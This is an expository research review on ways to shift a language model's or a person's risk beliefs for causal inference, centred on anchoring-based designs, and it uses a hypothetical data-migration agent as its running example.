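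Models sometimes speculate about the purpose of a strange input. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript of a bargaining game in which one player offers GPT-4o the entire pot of $10. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o considers whether the other player is testing it, and then accepts. This is a single transcript, and the suspicion concerns another player, so it doesn't show how often a model would recognize a researcher's report as false.

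Most scenarios in this kind of research are fictional; the migration agent's company, for example, may not exist. This fiction is less harmful than a false report because it is the same in both groups of runs, so it can't create a difference between them on its own. A false report differs between the groups and is often harder to believe in one of them. The shared fiction may still make the agent behave differently from how it would in a real job.

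### True information, supplied selectively

Researchers who study people often use information-provision experiments, in which they randomly give participants different pieces of information. Roth and Wohlfart (2020), in *How Do Expectations about the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, used one to study how Americans' beliefs about recession risk affect their expectations about their own finances. They randomly showed each respondent one of several professional forecasts of the probability of a recession. Because forecasters disagree, the researchers could move beliefs up or down without inventing anything. Respondents revised their beliefs about the economy in response to the forecast they saw.

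A simpler design gives true information to one group and nothing to the other. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues warn that the groups then differ both in what they were told and in whether they were told anything. Reading any risk estimate, even a low one, may make a migration agent think about risk when it otherwise wouldn't. Giving both groups an estimate avoids this problem.

Selective information can mislead a model even if every sentence is true. If the model reads in a ticket that the last migration lost records, but not that the nine before it went smoothly, it may overestimate the danger. A forecast can mislead in the same way if the model takes it for the consensus. The researcher can reduce this problem by describing the forecast as one of several, although the model may then give it less weight.

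True estimates that differ enough to move beliefs are also often hard to find, as Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues note. Researchers who work with models could collect differing estimates themselves by asking 20 engineers to assess the migration, then randomly giving the model either a high estimate or a low one. They could truthfully write in the ticket that one of 20 reviewers put the risk at 40%.

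People may give an estimate more weight because they trust the expert behind it. This changes how far their belief moves, which the researcher can measure. But their attitude to the source may also affect the decision directly, which economists call a source effect. For example, the migration agent might treat any warning from the security team as a request to stop, whether the team puts the risk at 10% or 40%. Such a direct effect violates the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the manipulation affects the decision only through the belief.

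Researchers can randomise the source, but they then need several credible sources whose effects balance out. Using the same source in both groups is simpler, and it removes any effect of the source that doesn't depend on the number. However, the agent may still infer from the number what the source wants. A reviewer who puts the risk at 40% probably doesn't want the migration to go ahead, and the agent may stop out of deference to the reviewer even if its own estimate of the risk is 5%.

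### Labels for suicidal messages

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave models true but incomplete information about a different kind of danger. They collected social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit support forum and 243 from X. Eight models replied to each post with and without labels describing its content. An automatic classifier labeled the Reddit posts with themes such as loneliness and feeling like a burden. Human annotators had labeled the other posts as describing self-harm.

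GPT-5-nano judged whether each reply refused to engage with the person and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The researchers call the share of replies with at least one fault the response risk. Response risk measures how safe the replies were, so it is not a risk belief.

On the Reddit posts, the labels reduced refusals by Llama 3.1 8B from 12.9% to 1.2% but raised its response risk from 55.5% to 71.8%. Response risk also rose significantly for three other models and didn't fall significantly for any. The results for the other posts were mixed. On the posts from X, the labels lowered MedGemma 1.5 4B's response risk from 21.4% to 9.1% but raised Gemma 3 27B's from 24.3% to 67.4%. With the label, Gemma 3 overlooked the person's distress less often, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6%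 to 63.2%. Some of these replies recommended irrelevant support services.

Goel and colleagues didn't ask the models how much danger they perceived, so it is unclear whether the labels made the models believe the writers were in greater danger, or whether such a belief made them less likely to refuse. Many of the Reddit posts were probably explicit enough for a model to recognise the danger without a label.

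The labels also came with new instructions. The ordinary prompt described the model as helpful and empathetic, and asked it to respond with kindness and useful information. The prompt with labels also described it as "safety-aware", told it to let the labels guide its sensitivity and language, and gave it the goal of writing a compassionate and practical reply. Either the instructions or the labels could have reduced refusals. The comparison also has the problem that Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues describe, because it was between a label and no label.

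Instructions had a large effect in another part of the study, where the models received a protocol, written with clinicians, that gave different instructions for three levels of danger. The protocol reduced Llama's response risk on the Reddit posts from 55.5% to 2.6% when Llama had to choose the level itself, and to 2.7% when the prompt stated the level. Once Llama had the protocol, telling it the level therefore made almost no difference to its response risk.

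Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved differently. On the posts from X, its response risk was 16.5% when it had to choose the level and 2.1% when the prompt stated the danger was "elevated". Both versions gave the same instructions for each level. Gemini may therefore have placed many posts at a lower level than the annotators' label implied and followed the wrong instructions. This result is better evidence that a risk assessment affects behaviour, although the protocol told the model to act on the assessment.

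An experiment on risk beliefs could avoid most of these problems by using posts that two classifiers disagree about. The researcher would pick one of the two classifiers at random, tell the model its result, and keep the instructions the same. In a separate conversation, the researcher would ask the model how likely the writer is to be in danger.

### Changing the real probability

The most truthful way to change a belief about an event is to change its probability and tell the respondent. *Beliefs and Actions in the Trust Game* (Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker, 2010) used this method with people. In the trust game, a first player who expects the second to return more money may send more, but the first player's generosity could explain both the expectation and the amount sent.

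In the experiment, a random process changed the amount that the second player sent back. The researchers told only the first player about the change, so the second player couldn't adjust what they sent back to offset it. A first player who learned that the amount would go up had good reason to expect more money back. Because the change was random, it was unrelated to how generous or trusting the first player was.

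Costa-Gomes and colleagues then used the random change as an instrument to estimate how beliefs affected the amount sent. The effect was statistically significant and similar in size to the estimate from an ordinary regression of actions on beliefs. The published version of *Beliefs and actions in the trust game* (2014) also reports a significant effect.

The similarity suggests that confounding didn't greatly exaggerate the relationship between beliefs and actions in this game. But two errors could also have cancelled out, with noise in people's stated beliefs weakening the relationship and a trait such as generosity strengthening it. An ordinary regression could therefore still be inaccurate for the migration agent, whereas a valid instrument avoids both errors.

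The manipulation may affect decisions in the trust game not only through the first player's belief about how much the second player will return. For example, if a larger return comes out of the second player's earnings, a first player who cares about fairness may respond to that as well. This problem arises only in games where the uncertain event is a payment between people.

For the migration agent, the researcher could build a simulated server that corrupts records in either 5% or 25% of runs, choose one rate at random, and state it in the ticket. This changes the probability of corruption but not the harm from losing the data or the downside of asking for approval. The researcher has to run the simulation at the stated rate, because otherwise the ticket would misstate the risk.

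A researcher can change the actual risk and tell the model the new figure, but only for events the researcher controls. A researcher can't change whether a particular patient has kidney disease, but could prepare two groups of patient records, one in which 10% have the disease and one in which 40% do. The researcher would then draw a record from a randomly chosen group and tell the model how common the disease is in that group. Using only descriptions that appear in both groups would keep the case details the same.

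A stated probability also leaves the model little to work out. If the ticket gives a risk of 25%, the agent may copy the number into its report and stop because it exceeds 10%. This would show that the agent acts on risks it is given, but not that it acts on its own assessment when a ticket contains no number.

The researcher could instead disclose a fact that changes the risk and let the agent estimate by how much. A verified backup would be a poor choice because it makes permanent loss less likely but also makes a failed migration less harmful. If the agent then proceeds, the researcher can't tell whether it did so because it thought failure was less likely or less harmful. The error rate of the connection between the servers would be a better choice, since it affects the chance of corruption without changing how bad corruption would be.

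### Instructing the model to hold a belief

A researcher can also tell a model what to believe. "Assume that the risk of data loss is 25%" is an instruction, so it can't be false, but "You believe that the risk is 25%" is a claim about the model and may be wrong. Either sentence will probably change the number the model reports. It is much harder to tell whether the model has changed its assessment or is only answering as if it had.

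Yadav and colleagues assigned what they call prosocial beliefs to six models playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In their version, the players could negotiate for up to five rounds, and neither received anything if they failed to agree. The prompt told each player that it was greedy, fair or selfless and explained what the word meant.

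These descriptions are about what a player wants, whereas a belief here would be an estimate, such as the probability that the other player will reject a $2 offer. The prompt also told the models to prioritize consistency with their assigned beliefs, so it changed both preferences and instructions.

The models usually chose a strategy for their opening offer that matched the personality they were given. Greedy players chose a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, fair players a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless players a generous one in 740 of 899. But they chose from a menu with options such as "Propose greedily" and "Propose fairly", so a model that had just read that it was greedy could pick the matching option without reasoning about the game.

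The amounts of money are more informative. Greedy proposers ended with 60–64% of the pot on average. Yadav and colleagues expected 70% or more, and suggest that training models to be cooperative may prevent them from acting fully greedy. But 70% was their benchmark for opening offers, and the final split also depends on the other player. In tests of four newer models, greedy proposers in all four opened with demands in the expected range. Claude Opus 4.8 then accepted an even split with greedy opponents after about five rounds, but took about 90% from selfless opponents in the first round.

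In another test with Claude Opus 4.8 in both roles, a selfless proposer offered the entire $10 to a selfless responder. The responder rejected the offer in every round until the last. The players had no reason to disagree about any fact, since each was trying to give the money to the other.

The assigned beliefs could also conflict with other instructions. Every proposer, including the selfless ones, had a prompt instruction to maximise its own share. In one game, a selfless proposer played by Llama 3.1 8B settled on an even split in its reasoning and then demanded $8 for itself.

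Telling the migration agent to believe that the risk is high and to act consistently with that belief would have the same flaw. The agent would probably stop, but only because the prompt had in effect told it to. Even without the instruction to be consistent, it might infer that the researcher wanted it to stop. Such instructions are still useful as a preliminary check. If the agent proceeds even when the prompt tells it to assume a 90% risk, a subtler manipulation is unlikely to change its decision.

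### A question that mentions a number

To shift people's beliefs, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues first ask whether a quantity is greater or less than a randomly chosen number, called an anchor, and then ask for an estimate. One version of the migration ticket could ask whether the chance of data loss is higher or lower than 5%, and the other could use 60%.

The question makes no claim about the risk, so it can't be false. It cites no expert and doesn't change the payoffs or the agent's orders. The two versions differ only in the number. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues concede that it is still a hidden manipulation, since respondents don't know why they're being asked about that number. They think it is ethically harmless because people often consider possible values in surveys and discussions, and nobody tells respondents to accept the number.

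A respondent may still take the number as a hint, since people who ask about a particular figure usually have a reason for choosing it. The researcher can discourage this by truthfully saying that the number was chosen at random, but this may also weaken the number's effect.

A model may also recognise the technique. In another transcript from Yadav and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B described an opening demand for $8 as an attempt to set a "psychological anchor" and rejected the offer. The other player there had an obvious motive to manipulate it. A model that recognises an anchor in a question about data loss has less reason to distrust the rest of the ticket than if it had found a false statement, but its belief won't change if it disregards the number.

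A question that mentions a number can easily avoid saying anything false, but it might move a model's belief very little. Even a truthful question could also affect the decision in some way other than through the belief. In Zheng's investment experiment, irrelevant images that made no false claims changed the models' choices while leaving their reported probabilities almost the same.

| Manipulation | Is it truthful? | Does it move the belief? | Does it leave payoffs and instructions alone? | Can it be randomised? |
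|---|---|---|---|---|
| False risk report | No | Probably, unless the model detects the falsehood | Yes, but detection gives the model a new reason to act | Yes |
| Selected true information | Yes, but omissions can mislead | It does in people, if the estimates differ enough | Yes, but the model may defer to the source | Yes |
| Real change in probability, disclosed | Yes | Very likely, but the model may just copy the number | Yes, if the change affects only the probability | Yes, if the researcher controls the event |
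| Instruction to hold a belief | An order makes no claim, but "You believe…" may be false | It changes the stated belief, but perhaps not the internal assessment | No | Yes |
| Question that mentions a number | Yes, because it makes no claim | It does in people, but a model may disregard the number | Yes | Yes |

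## The anchoring-based design and its results with people

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop only at 10 or 65. After each spin, they asked the participant whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then to estimate the percentage. People who had seen 65 gave higher estimates than people who had seen 10, although the number was irrelevant to the question. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and have replicated it many times.

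Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues use anchoring, which most research treats as an error to avoid, to shift beliefs at random. They call their method the Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD).

### The two questions

ABCD adds one question to an ordinary survey. A researcher interested in beliefs about some quantity A randomly gives each person a high or a low anchor, a, and asks two questions:

1. Is A greater or less than a?
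2. What is A?

The researcher then measures the outcome, either immediately or later. For example, the researcher would mention either the 5% or the 60% anchor in each migration ticket, then ask the agent for its own estimate and finally for its decision.

The answers to the second question show whether the anchor moved the belief, a step called the first stage. The researcher estimates the effect of the belief on the outcome by dividing the difference in average outcomes between the two groups by the difference in their average beliefs. If the 60% anchor raised the average stated risk by ten percentage points and the share of runs that stop by five, the estimate would be a rise of half a percentage point in the share of runs that stop for each percentage point of stated risk.

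The method divides by the first stage, which is the anchor's effect on the belief, so the result is unreliable when that effect is small or uncertain. Researchers check this with an F-statistic, which compares the effect with the variation expected from chance. By convention, the F-statistic should be above 10.

### Beliefs about a recession

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues ran eight experiments with 3,299 people in Israel between July and September 2024. They studied two topics, recessions and charitable giving, in four rounds. In the third round, they re-interviewed people from the second.

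The recession experiment adapted Roth and Wohlfart's study, using anchors in place of professional forecasts. In the first round, 1,012 people were each given an anchor of either 5% or 40% and said whether the chance of a recession in the coming quarter was above or below it. They then gave their own estimate on a slider from 0 to 100%.

The higher anchor raised the average estimate by only 3.49 percentage points, with an F-statistic of 4.96. Given the sampling error, the true shift could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 6.6 points. Calculating the effect of the belief requires dividing by this shift, and dividing by 0.4 gives an answer more than ten times as large as dividing by 6.6, so Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues did not estimate that effect. They had chosen anchors close to the forecasts in Roth and Wohlfart's American study, but Israelis were unusually pessimistic about their economy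 that summer, and both anchors were below the average estimate.

For the second round, they recruited 1,257 new people and used anchors of 10% and 80%. The higher anchor now raised the average estimate by 16.09 points (F = 50.06). The anchoring index, which is the difference in average estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, rose from 0.10 to 0.23.

They then estimated how much a one-point increase in the believed chance of a recession changed four other answers. The table compares these estimates with those from an ordinary regression, which confounders can bias.

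| Question | Form of the answer | Ordinary regression | Estimate using the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will national unemployment be higher in a year? | Percentage chance | 0.609 | 0.537 |
| Will you lose your main job within a year? | Percentage chance | 0.224 | 0.229 |
| What will happen to national unemployment? | Five phrases, from "increase greatly" to "decrease greatly" | −0.014 | −0.0004 |
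| How will your household's finances change? | Seven phrases, from "much worse" to "much better" | −0.013 | 0.003 |

The anchor-based estimates for the two percentage questions were statistically significant. When people believed a recession was ten percentage points more likely, they put the chance of rising unemployment about five points higher. The questions answered in phrases showed no significant effect. When Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues reduced each set of phrases to two categories, they still found no effect on expected unemployment. For household finances, they found a barely significant effect in the wrong direction, in which a higher believed chance of recession made people slightly more optimistic.

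They suggest that the results differ from Roth and Wohlfart's because Israel in 2024 was unlike the United States in 2017, or because people in the original study were reacting to the experts behind the forecasts. Neither explains why the results differ between the two questions about national unemployment, which mean almost the same thing and were answered by the same people.

### Beliefs about charitable giving

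In the other experiment, people said whether the average Israeli household gives more or less than 120 shekels a year to charity, or more or less than 12,000. They then estimated the average. The outcome was how much of a 100,000-shekel prize they would donate if they won it.

These anchors worked much better. In the second round, which included a group with no anchor, the typical estimate was about 140 shekels after the low anchor, 300 with no anchor and 960 after the high one. The F-statistics were 321 in the first round and 174 in the second.

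Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues analysed beliefs and intended donations on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of one means multiplying by ten. The coefficient was 0.283 in the first round, so someone who believes that households give ten times as much intends to donate 10^0.283, or 1.92, times as much. In the second round it was 0.194. The paper converts this to a factor of 1.61, but 10^0.194 is 1.56, and rounding in the coefficient can't explain the difference. The corrected factor is about 19% smaller than the first round's, not 16% as the paper reports.

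The error is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The second-round factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.4, so the result only just reaches statistical significance. The two rounds are consistent, and averaging their coefficients, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 0.24, or a factor of 1.74.

Ordinary regressions gave larger coefficients, 0.369 in the first round and 0.438 in the second. The first-round gap between 0.369 and 0.283 could easily arise by chance, given standard errors of 0.046 and 0.093, although Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues say it shows the importance of correcting for confounders. The second-round gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and confounding by traits such as generosity could account for it.

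### Choosing the anchors

The failure of the first recession experiment shows that the results depend heavily on the choice of anchors. In the fourth round, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues therefore gave each of 1,030 new people one of 51 recession anchors, from 0 to 100% in steps of two, and one of 49 donation anchors, from zero to a million shekels.

Recession estimates hardly changed across anchors from 0 to 40%, averaging about 43%. They rose fastest for anchors between 40% and 55%, which are close to what people believed without an anchor, and more slowly between 80% and 90%. Above that they levelled off, with the highest average at about 63%. The original anchors of 5% and 40% were therefore both in the flat range, while 10% and 80% were on either side of the steep one.

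Donation estimates rose steadily with anchors between 50 and 20,000 shekels. Outside that range, the anchor had little effect, and some very high anchors led to lower estimates. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues suggest that people adjust further away from an anchor when it is implausible.

The variance of the final estimate falls with the square of the gap between the average beliefs. In the smoothed results for donations, anchors of 120 and 12,000 shekels separated average beliefs by 0.93 on the logarithmic scale. Anchors of 10 and 40,000 would have separated them by 1.34, which would have roughly halved the variance, as doubling the number of participants would.

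Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues advise running a pilot without anchors, then choosing anchors near the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answers. They call this a conjecture, and the evidence for it covers only two topics, recessions and donations. For each topic, they fitted a curve to the results and found the anchors that gave the lowest and highest estimates. These were at the 12th and 95th percentiles for recessions, and at the 1st and 95th for donations. The choice of low anchor mattered little for recessions, however, because estimates barely changed for anchors up to 40%.

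Other research supports using anchors far from the typical answer. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, found that more extreme anchors had larger effects. The reversals for donations suggest that this pattern has a limit.

The percentile rule relies on people disagreeing. An agent might give the same answer every time, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with its danger ratings in two of Sun and colleagues' tasks. If an agent answered 25% in all 100 runs of the migration ticket without an anchor, the 5th and 95th percentiles would both be 25%. The researcher would have to try a range of anchors on each scenario instead, as in the fourth round.

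### How long the effect lasts

Five days after the second round, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues began inviting its participants back. On average, 8.8 days after that round, 895 of them answered the same questions without anchors. People who had seen the high recession anchor still gave estimates 4.71 points higher than those who had seen the low one, which was 29% of the original difference. For donations, the difference between the groups fell from sevenfold to twofold.

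In July 2026, an anchoring researcher reviewed the paper on PREreview (2026), a site for public reviews of research. The reviewer thinks ABCD is promising but objects that the paper doesn't appear to test whether the later effects were smaller than the immediate ones. A formal test would probably confirm that they were, at least for donations, where a rough calculation puts the drop at about seven times its standard error. The reviewer also points out that most people returned after about seven or ten days, so the data provide little evidence about the shape of the decline.

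Earlier evidence on how long anchoring lasts is mixed. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Mussweiler that found no apparent decay after a week, and a 2008 study by Blankenship and colleagues that found considerable decay. In the 2008 study, anchoring lasted longer when people had more capacity to think about their answers.

Lasting effects are evidence that an anchor does more than briefly change how people use a scale. But people may have remembered the figure they gave the first time and repeated it, whether or not they still found it convincing. The effect fading over days is not a concern with the migration agent, because it can give its estimate and its decision in one conversation.

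### Whether the anchor works only through the belief

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues are mistaken in writing that randomly assigning the anchors satisfies the exclusion restriction. Random assignment ensures that any systematic difference between the groups comes from the anchors, but it doesn't determine how the anchors produce that difference. For example, a researcher could put a red banner on a randomly chosen half of the migration tickets. The banner might raise the agent's risk estimate and separately trigger a habit of asking for approval, in which case it would affect the decision by a route other than the belief.

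Later in the paper they say, more defensibly, that nobody can verify the exclusion restriction but that it is highly plausible for anchors. They argue that an anchor gives no information and affects only the quantity in the question.

They support this with placebo tests, which check whether an anchor for one topic changes beliefs about another. The first survey also asked how well the flu vaccine works, with anchors of 10% and 90%. The recession anchors had no significant effect on beliefs about the vaccine or household donations, and the vaccine anchors had no significant effect on beliefs about donations. The vaccine and donation anchors clearly changed beliefs about their own topics.

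These results make it less likely that a high number makes people give high answers to everything. But the placebo tests didn't cover beliefs closely related to a recession, such as how deep it would be or whether the government would respond well. A recession anchor is much more likely to affect these beliefs than beliefs about flu vaccines, and either could change what people expect to happen to unemployment. One way to fill the gap would be to ask for several estimates after a single anchor and see how the effect varies with each question's similarity to the original, as *Similarity, multiple estimations, and the anchoring effect* (2019) did.

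The tests also provide only weak evidence on whether an anchor affects unrelated answers given on the same scale. Only the test of whether recession anchors affected vaccine beliefs used percentages for both. Its anchors, 5% and 40%, had barely moved beliefs about a recession, so the test had little chance of finding an effect on vaccine beliefs. When the researchers switched to anchors of 10% and 80%, the only unrelated belief they measured was an amount in shekels, not a percentage.

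Strong recession anchors shifted the answers people gave as percentages but not the answers they gave in phrases. This would happen if the 80% in the first question pulled later percentages upwards without changing anyone's view of the economy. The phrase scales are coarser, but this alone doesn't explain the result, because answers in phrases were clearly related to beliefs about a recession in the ordinary regressions. The anchor-based estimates are also precise enough to rule out effects as large as the regression estimates. Asking for the chance of an unrelated event straight after the strong recession anchors would show whether this carry-over is the cause.

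The donation experiment has a similar weakness because both the anchor and the outcome are sums of money given to charity. Someone who has just considered 12,000 shekels may think of a larger sum when asked how much of a prize to donate, whatever they believe about other households.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues argue that anchors don't spread in this way, citing an experiment from Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). Thirty-two students judged whether a dimension of a building was above or below an anchor, for example whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than 150 metres. Half then estimated the same dimension, and the other half estimated a different one, such as the gate's width. The high anchor raised estimates of the same dimension by 1.75 standard deviations compared with the low anchor, but raised estimates of the different dimension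 by only 0.24.

That is a large contrast, but even a spillover of 0.24 would matter for ABCD. In the first donation experiment, the high anchor raised intended donations by about 0.19 standard deviations. A direct effect of the anchor on donations, no bigger than the spillover to a building's other dimension, could therefore account for the entire result. With eight students in each group, the 0.24 estimate is very imprecise and may be due to chance, but the experiment is also too small to show that spillovers are negligible.

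People may also treat the anchor as a hint. Strack and Mussweiler told their students that the numbers were random, but the published ABCD questionnaire contains no such statement. In the metastudy, anchors had less effect when they were less informative about the right answer. If ABCD's respondents took 12,000 shekels as a hint, the anchor was partly information from a source, which the design is supposed to avoid.

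### Intentions and real decisions

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues present ABCD as a way to find out how beliefs affect decisions, but nobody in their experiments made a decision with consequences. The recession experiment measured other expectations, such as whether unemployment would rise, so it estimates the effect of one belief on another. The donation experiment measured what people said they would do with a prize they hadn't won. The reviewer on PREreview concludes that it is difficult to speak of an effect on decisions until someone measures real decisions.

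Anchors can influence consequential judgements. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which anchors biased judges' decisions, experts' estimates of house prices and the outcomes of negotiations. However, *Replicating anchoring effects*, by the economist Jason Collins, quotes a study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that found very weak effects on how people valued ordinary goods and none on how they valued lotteries.

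In many of these studies, the decision is itself a number, such as a price, so an anchor can affect it directly. The migration agent chooses between proceeding and stopping, which removes this most obvious route for carry-over. In these experiments, however, ABCD worked only on outcomes that people expressed as numbers. It failed to find the expected effects on the two sets of phrases, which were the only other outcomes.

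### Theories of anchoring

Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and their theories have different implications for ABCD. Tversky and Kahneman proposed insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor and move towards a better answer but stop too soon. Someone asked about a 60% risk might work downwards and stop at the first plausible figure, say 40%. This theory does not easily explain the effect of anchors that are already plausible. Strack and Mussweiler cite a study of a house listed at $74,900, in which anchors from $65,900 to $83,900 changed estimates of its price, although people had no obvious reason to adjust away from any of them.

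Another possible reason for stopping short is that uncertain people avoid extreme answers, as *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes.

Röseler and colleagues tested the adjustment theory by limiting people's time. The theory says people move away from the anchor step by step, so they should end up closer to it when they have to hurry. In four experiments with 898 participants, this didn't happen. In one, people guessed the lengths of rivers, and their answers were on average 1,567 kilometres longer for rivers with high anchors than for similar rivers with low ones. A two-minute limit made no significant difference. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the theory, though they still consider adjustment the most promising basis for a better one.

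Strack and Mussweiler's results do not fit the numeric priming theory, which says that an anchor only brings nearby numbers to mind. If that were so, the anchor should affect estimates of the Brandenburg Gate's width as much as estimates of its height, but it did not.

They proposed the selective accessibility theory instead. To decide whether the gate is taller than 150 metres, people imagine that it is about that tall and search their memories for facts that fit. Those facts are still fresh in their minds when they make their own estimate. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues favour this theory, partly because the anchors in their experiments affected only the intended beliefs and the effects lasted for days.

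The reviewer on PREreview objects that research has shown both insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility to be wrong. The reviewer cites the Röseler paper, which they co-authored, against adjustment, and *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) against selective accessibility. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* also reports evidence against selective accessibility. People had to name an example of the kind of thing they had just compared with an anchor. If comparing brings matching facts to mind, the examples should have matched the anchor, but they didn't. The results of the metastudy also fit adjustment better than selective accessibility.

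The theory still has some support. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, used the theory to predict that anchoring would disappear if both questions brought the same facts to mind, and found that it did. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eye movements and concluded that *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*. On balance, the theory looks doubtful, but calling it wrong would go a little too far.

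The scale distortion theory, if correct, would be the most damaging to ABCD. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, who proposed it in 2012, argue that an anchor changes how people use a scale but not their impression of the object. After thinking about 15 pounds, a person may feel that 1,000 pounds is too much for a giraffe and give a lower figure, even though they imagine the same animal. The first stage would then measure a change in language rather than in belief.

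The evidence is mostly against scale distortion as a general account of anchoring. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had people compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on a single scale before estimating each object. If the theory were right, each new anchor should have overwritten the distortion from the last, but each estimate still moved towards its own anchor. The ABCD experiments also found effects that lasted over a week, which are hard to explain by a momentary distortion. These lasting effects don't favour selective accessibility in particular, because an estimate reached by adjusting from an anchor could last just as long.

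### What ABCD loses if selective accessibility is wrong

The reviewer thinks the lack of an accepted theory of anchoring doesn't make ABCD less useful. This is right about the first stage, because researchers can see whether an anchor moves stated beliefs without knowing why. The same applies to language models, whose estimates also shift towards irrelevant numbers, as Owusu and Feldman (2026) note in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*.

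Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues do, however, use selective accessibility to argue for the exclusion restriction. They reason that an anchor brings to mind values of one quantity and so shouldn't affect others. Without the theory, they would have only their placebo tests and the claim that an anchor gives no information. The table shows what each theory implies if a researcher asks a person whether the risk of data loss is above or below 60%.

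| Theory | What the question does | Consequence for ABCD |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | The person starts at 60% and stops at the highest risk that seems plausible | The decision may not change unless the person relies on the figure they stated |
| Numeric priming | Numbers near 60 come to mind | The anchor can directly shift any decision that is itself a number |
| Selective accessibility | Reasons why the risk could be 60% come to mind | The belief changes, but the same reasons may affect the decision separately |
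| Scale distortion | Each percentage feels smaller than it did | The stated risk rises while the person's view of the danger stays the same |

Even if selective accessibility is true, the exclusion restriction may not hold. A person who tries to imagine a 60% risk of losing customer records may picture angry customers, and stop because the loss now seems worse. But the theory does imply that people think differently about the danger after seeing the anchor. Under insufficient adjustment, a person might consider anything from 10% to 40% plausible both before and after the question, and the anchor would only determine which end of that range they report.

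If an anchor changes people's stated beliefs more than their actual beliefs, ABCD will tend to underestimate the effect of beliefs, because it divides by the change in stated beliefs. This could also explain why ABCD gave a coefficient of 0.194 in the second donation experiment, while ordinary regression gave 0.438. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues attribute such gaps to confounders in the ordinary regression, but the anchor may have changed the figure people wrote down more than their view of how generous other households are.

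## How strongly anchors move models, compared with people

An anchor can work as an instrument for a model's risk belief only if it moves the belief the model states. Researchers have tested anchoring in models from GPT-2 to Claude Sonnet 5.5, mostly with factual questions such as how many fjords Norway has. Their results range from no effect to effects larger than those in people. The models differ, but so do the questions, the presentation of the anchors and the measures of the effect.

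### The anchoring index

The anchoring index is the difference between the average estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. If the migration agent states an average risk of 39% after the 60% anchor and 17% after the 5% anchor, the index is 22/55, or 0.4. An agent that ignores the anchors has an index of 0, and an agent that repeats them has an index of 1. A negative index means that the high anchor led to lower estimates than the low anchor.

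The index varies with the question, and even with the anchors used for the same question. In the ABCD recession experiments, it was 0.10 with the first pair of anchors and 0.23 with the second. The ABCD donation results give an index of 0.37 to 0.42 on a logarithmic scale, where the anchors of 120 and 12,000 shekels are 2 apart. In the second round, for example, the typical estimates of 140 and 960 shekels were 0.84 apart, which gives an index of 0.42.

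A single index doesn't show how much each anchor contributed, but researchers can measure this by adding a group with no anchor. In the donation experiment, that group typically estimated 300 shekels. Estimates moved 83% of the way from 300 to the low anchor, but only 32% of the way to the high anchor. The high anchor produced the larger shift on the logarithmic scale (0.51 up, compared with 0.33 down), but it was also much further from 300.

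### Tests that ask for a comparison

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used almost the same procedure as ABCD. They asked 11 models 60 questions. Each model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor, such as 2,500 for the number of Norwegian fjords, and then gave its own answer. For all but one model, they repeated this 100 times with each anchor.

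The three most capable models had the lowest average index: 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.32 for Qwen3 235B and 0.34 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest, at 0.62. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models are anchored at least as strongly as people. That is true of six of the 11 models, but not of the three most capable. If they had used the ABCD recession experiment as their benchmark, all 11 would have looked more anchored than people.

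They also ignored the index's sign, which can exaggerate anchoring. If a model's index is 0.2 on half the questions and −0.2 on the other half, its average is zero, but the average of its absolute values is 0.2. They capped the index at 1 too, which has the opposite effect.

The strength of anchoring varies widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the two anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. By this standard, DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 32% of the questions. On the rest, its index could have averaged at most about 0.22. A researcher who wants to anchor the migration agent therefore has to check that the anchors work in each scenario.

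In another test, Huang and colleagues mentioned an irrelevant number without asking for a comparison. For example, they told the model that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked how much a pelican weighs. The number changed Qwen3's answer by more than 20% on only 5% of questions, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. The first test used a different threshold, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the low rates for Qwen3 and GPT-4o are a reason for a researcher to keep ABCD's comparison question.

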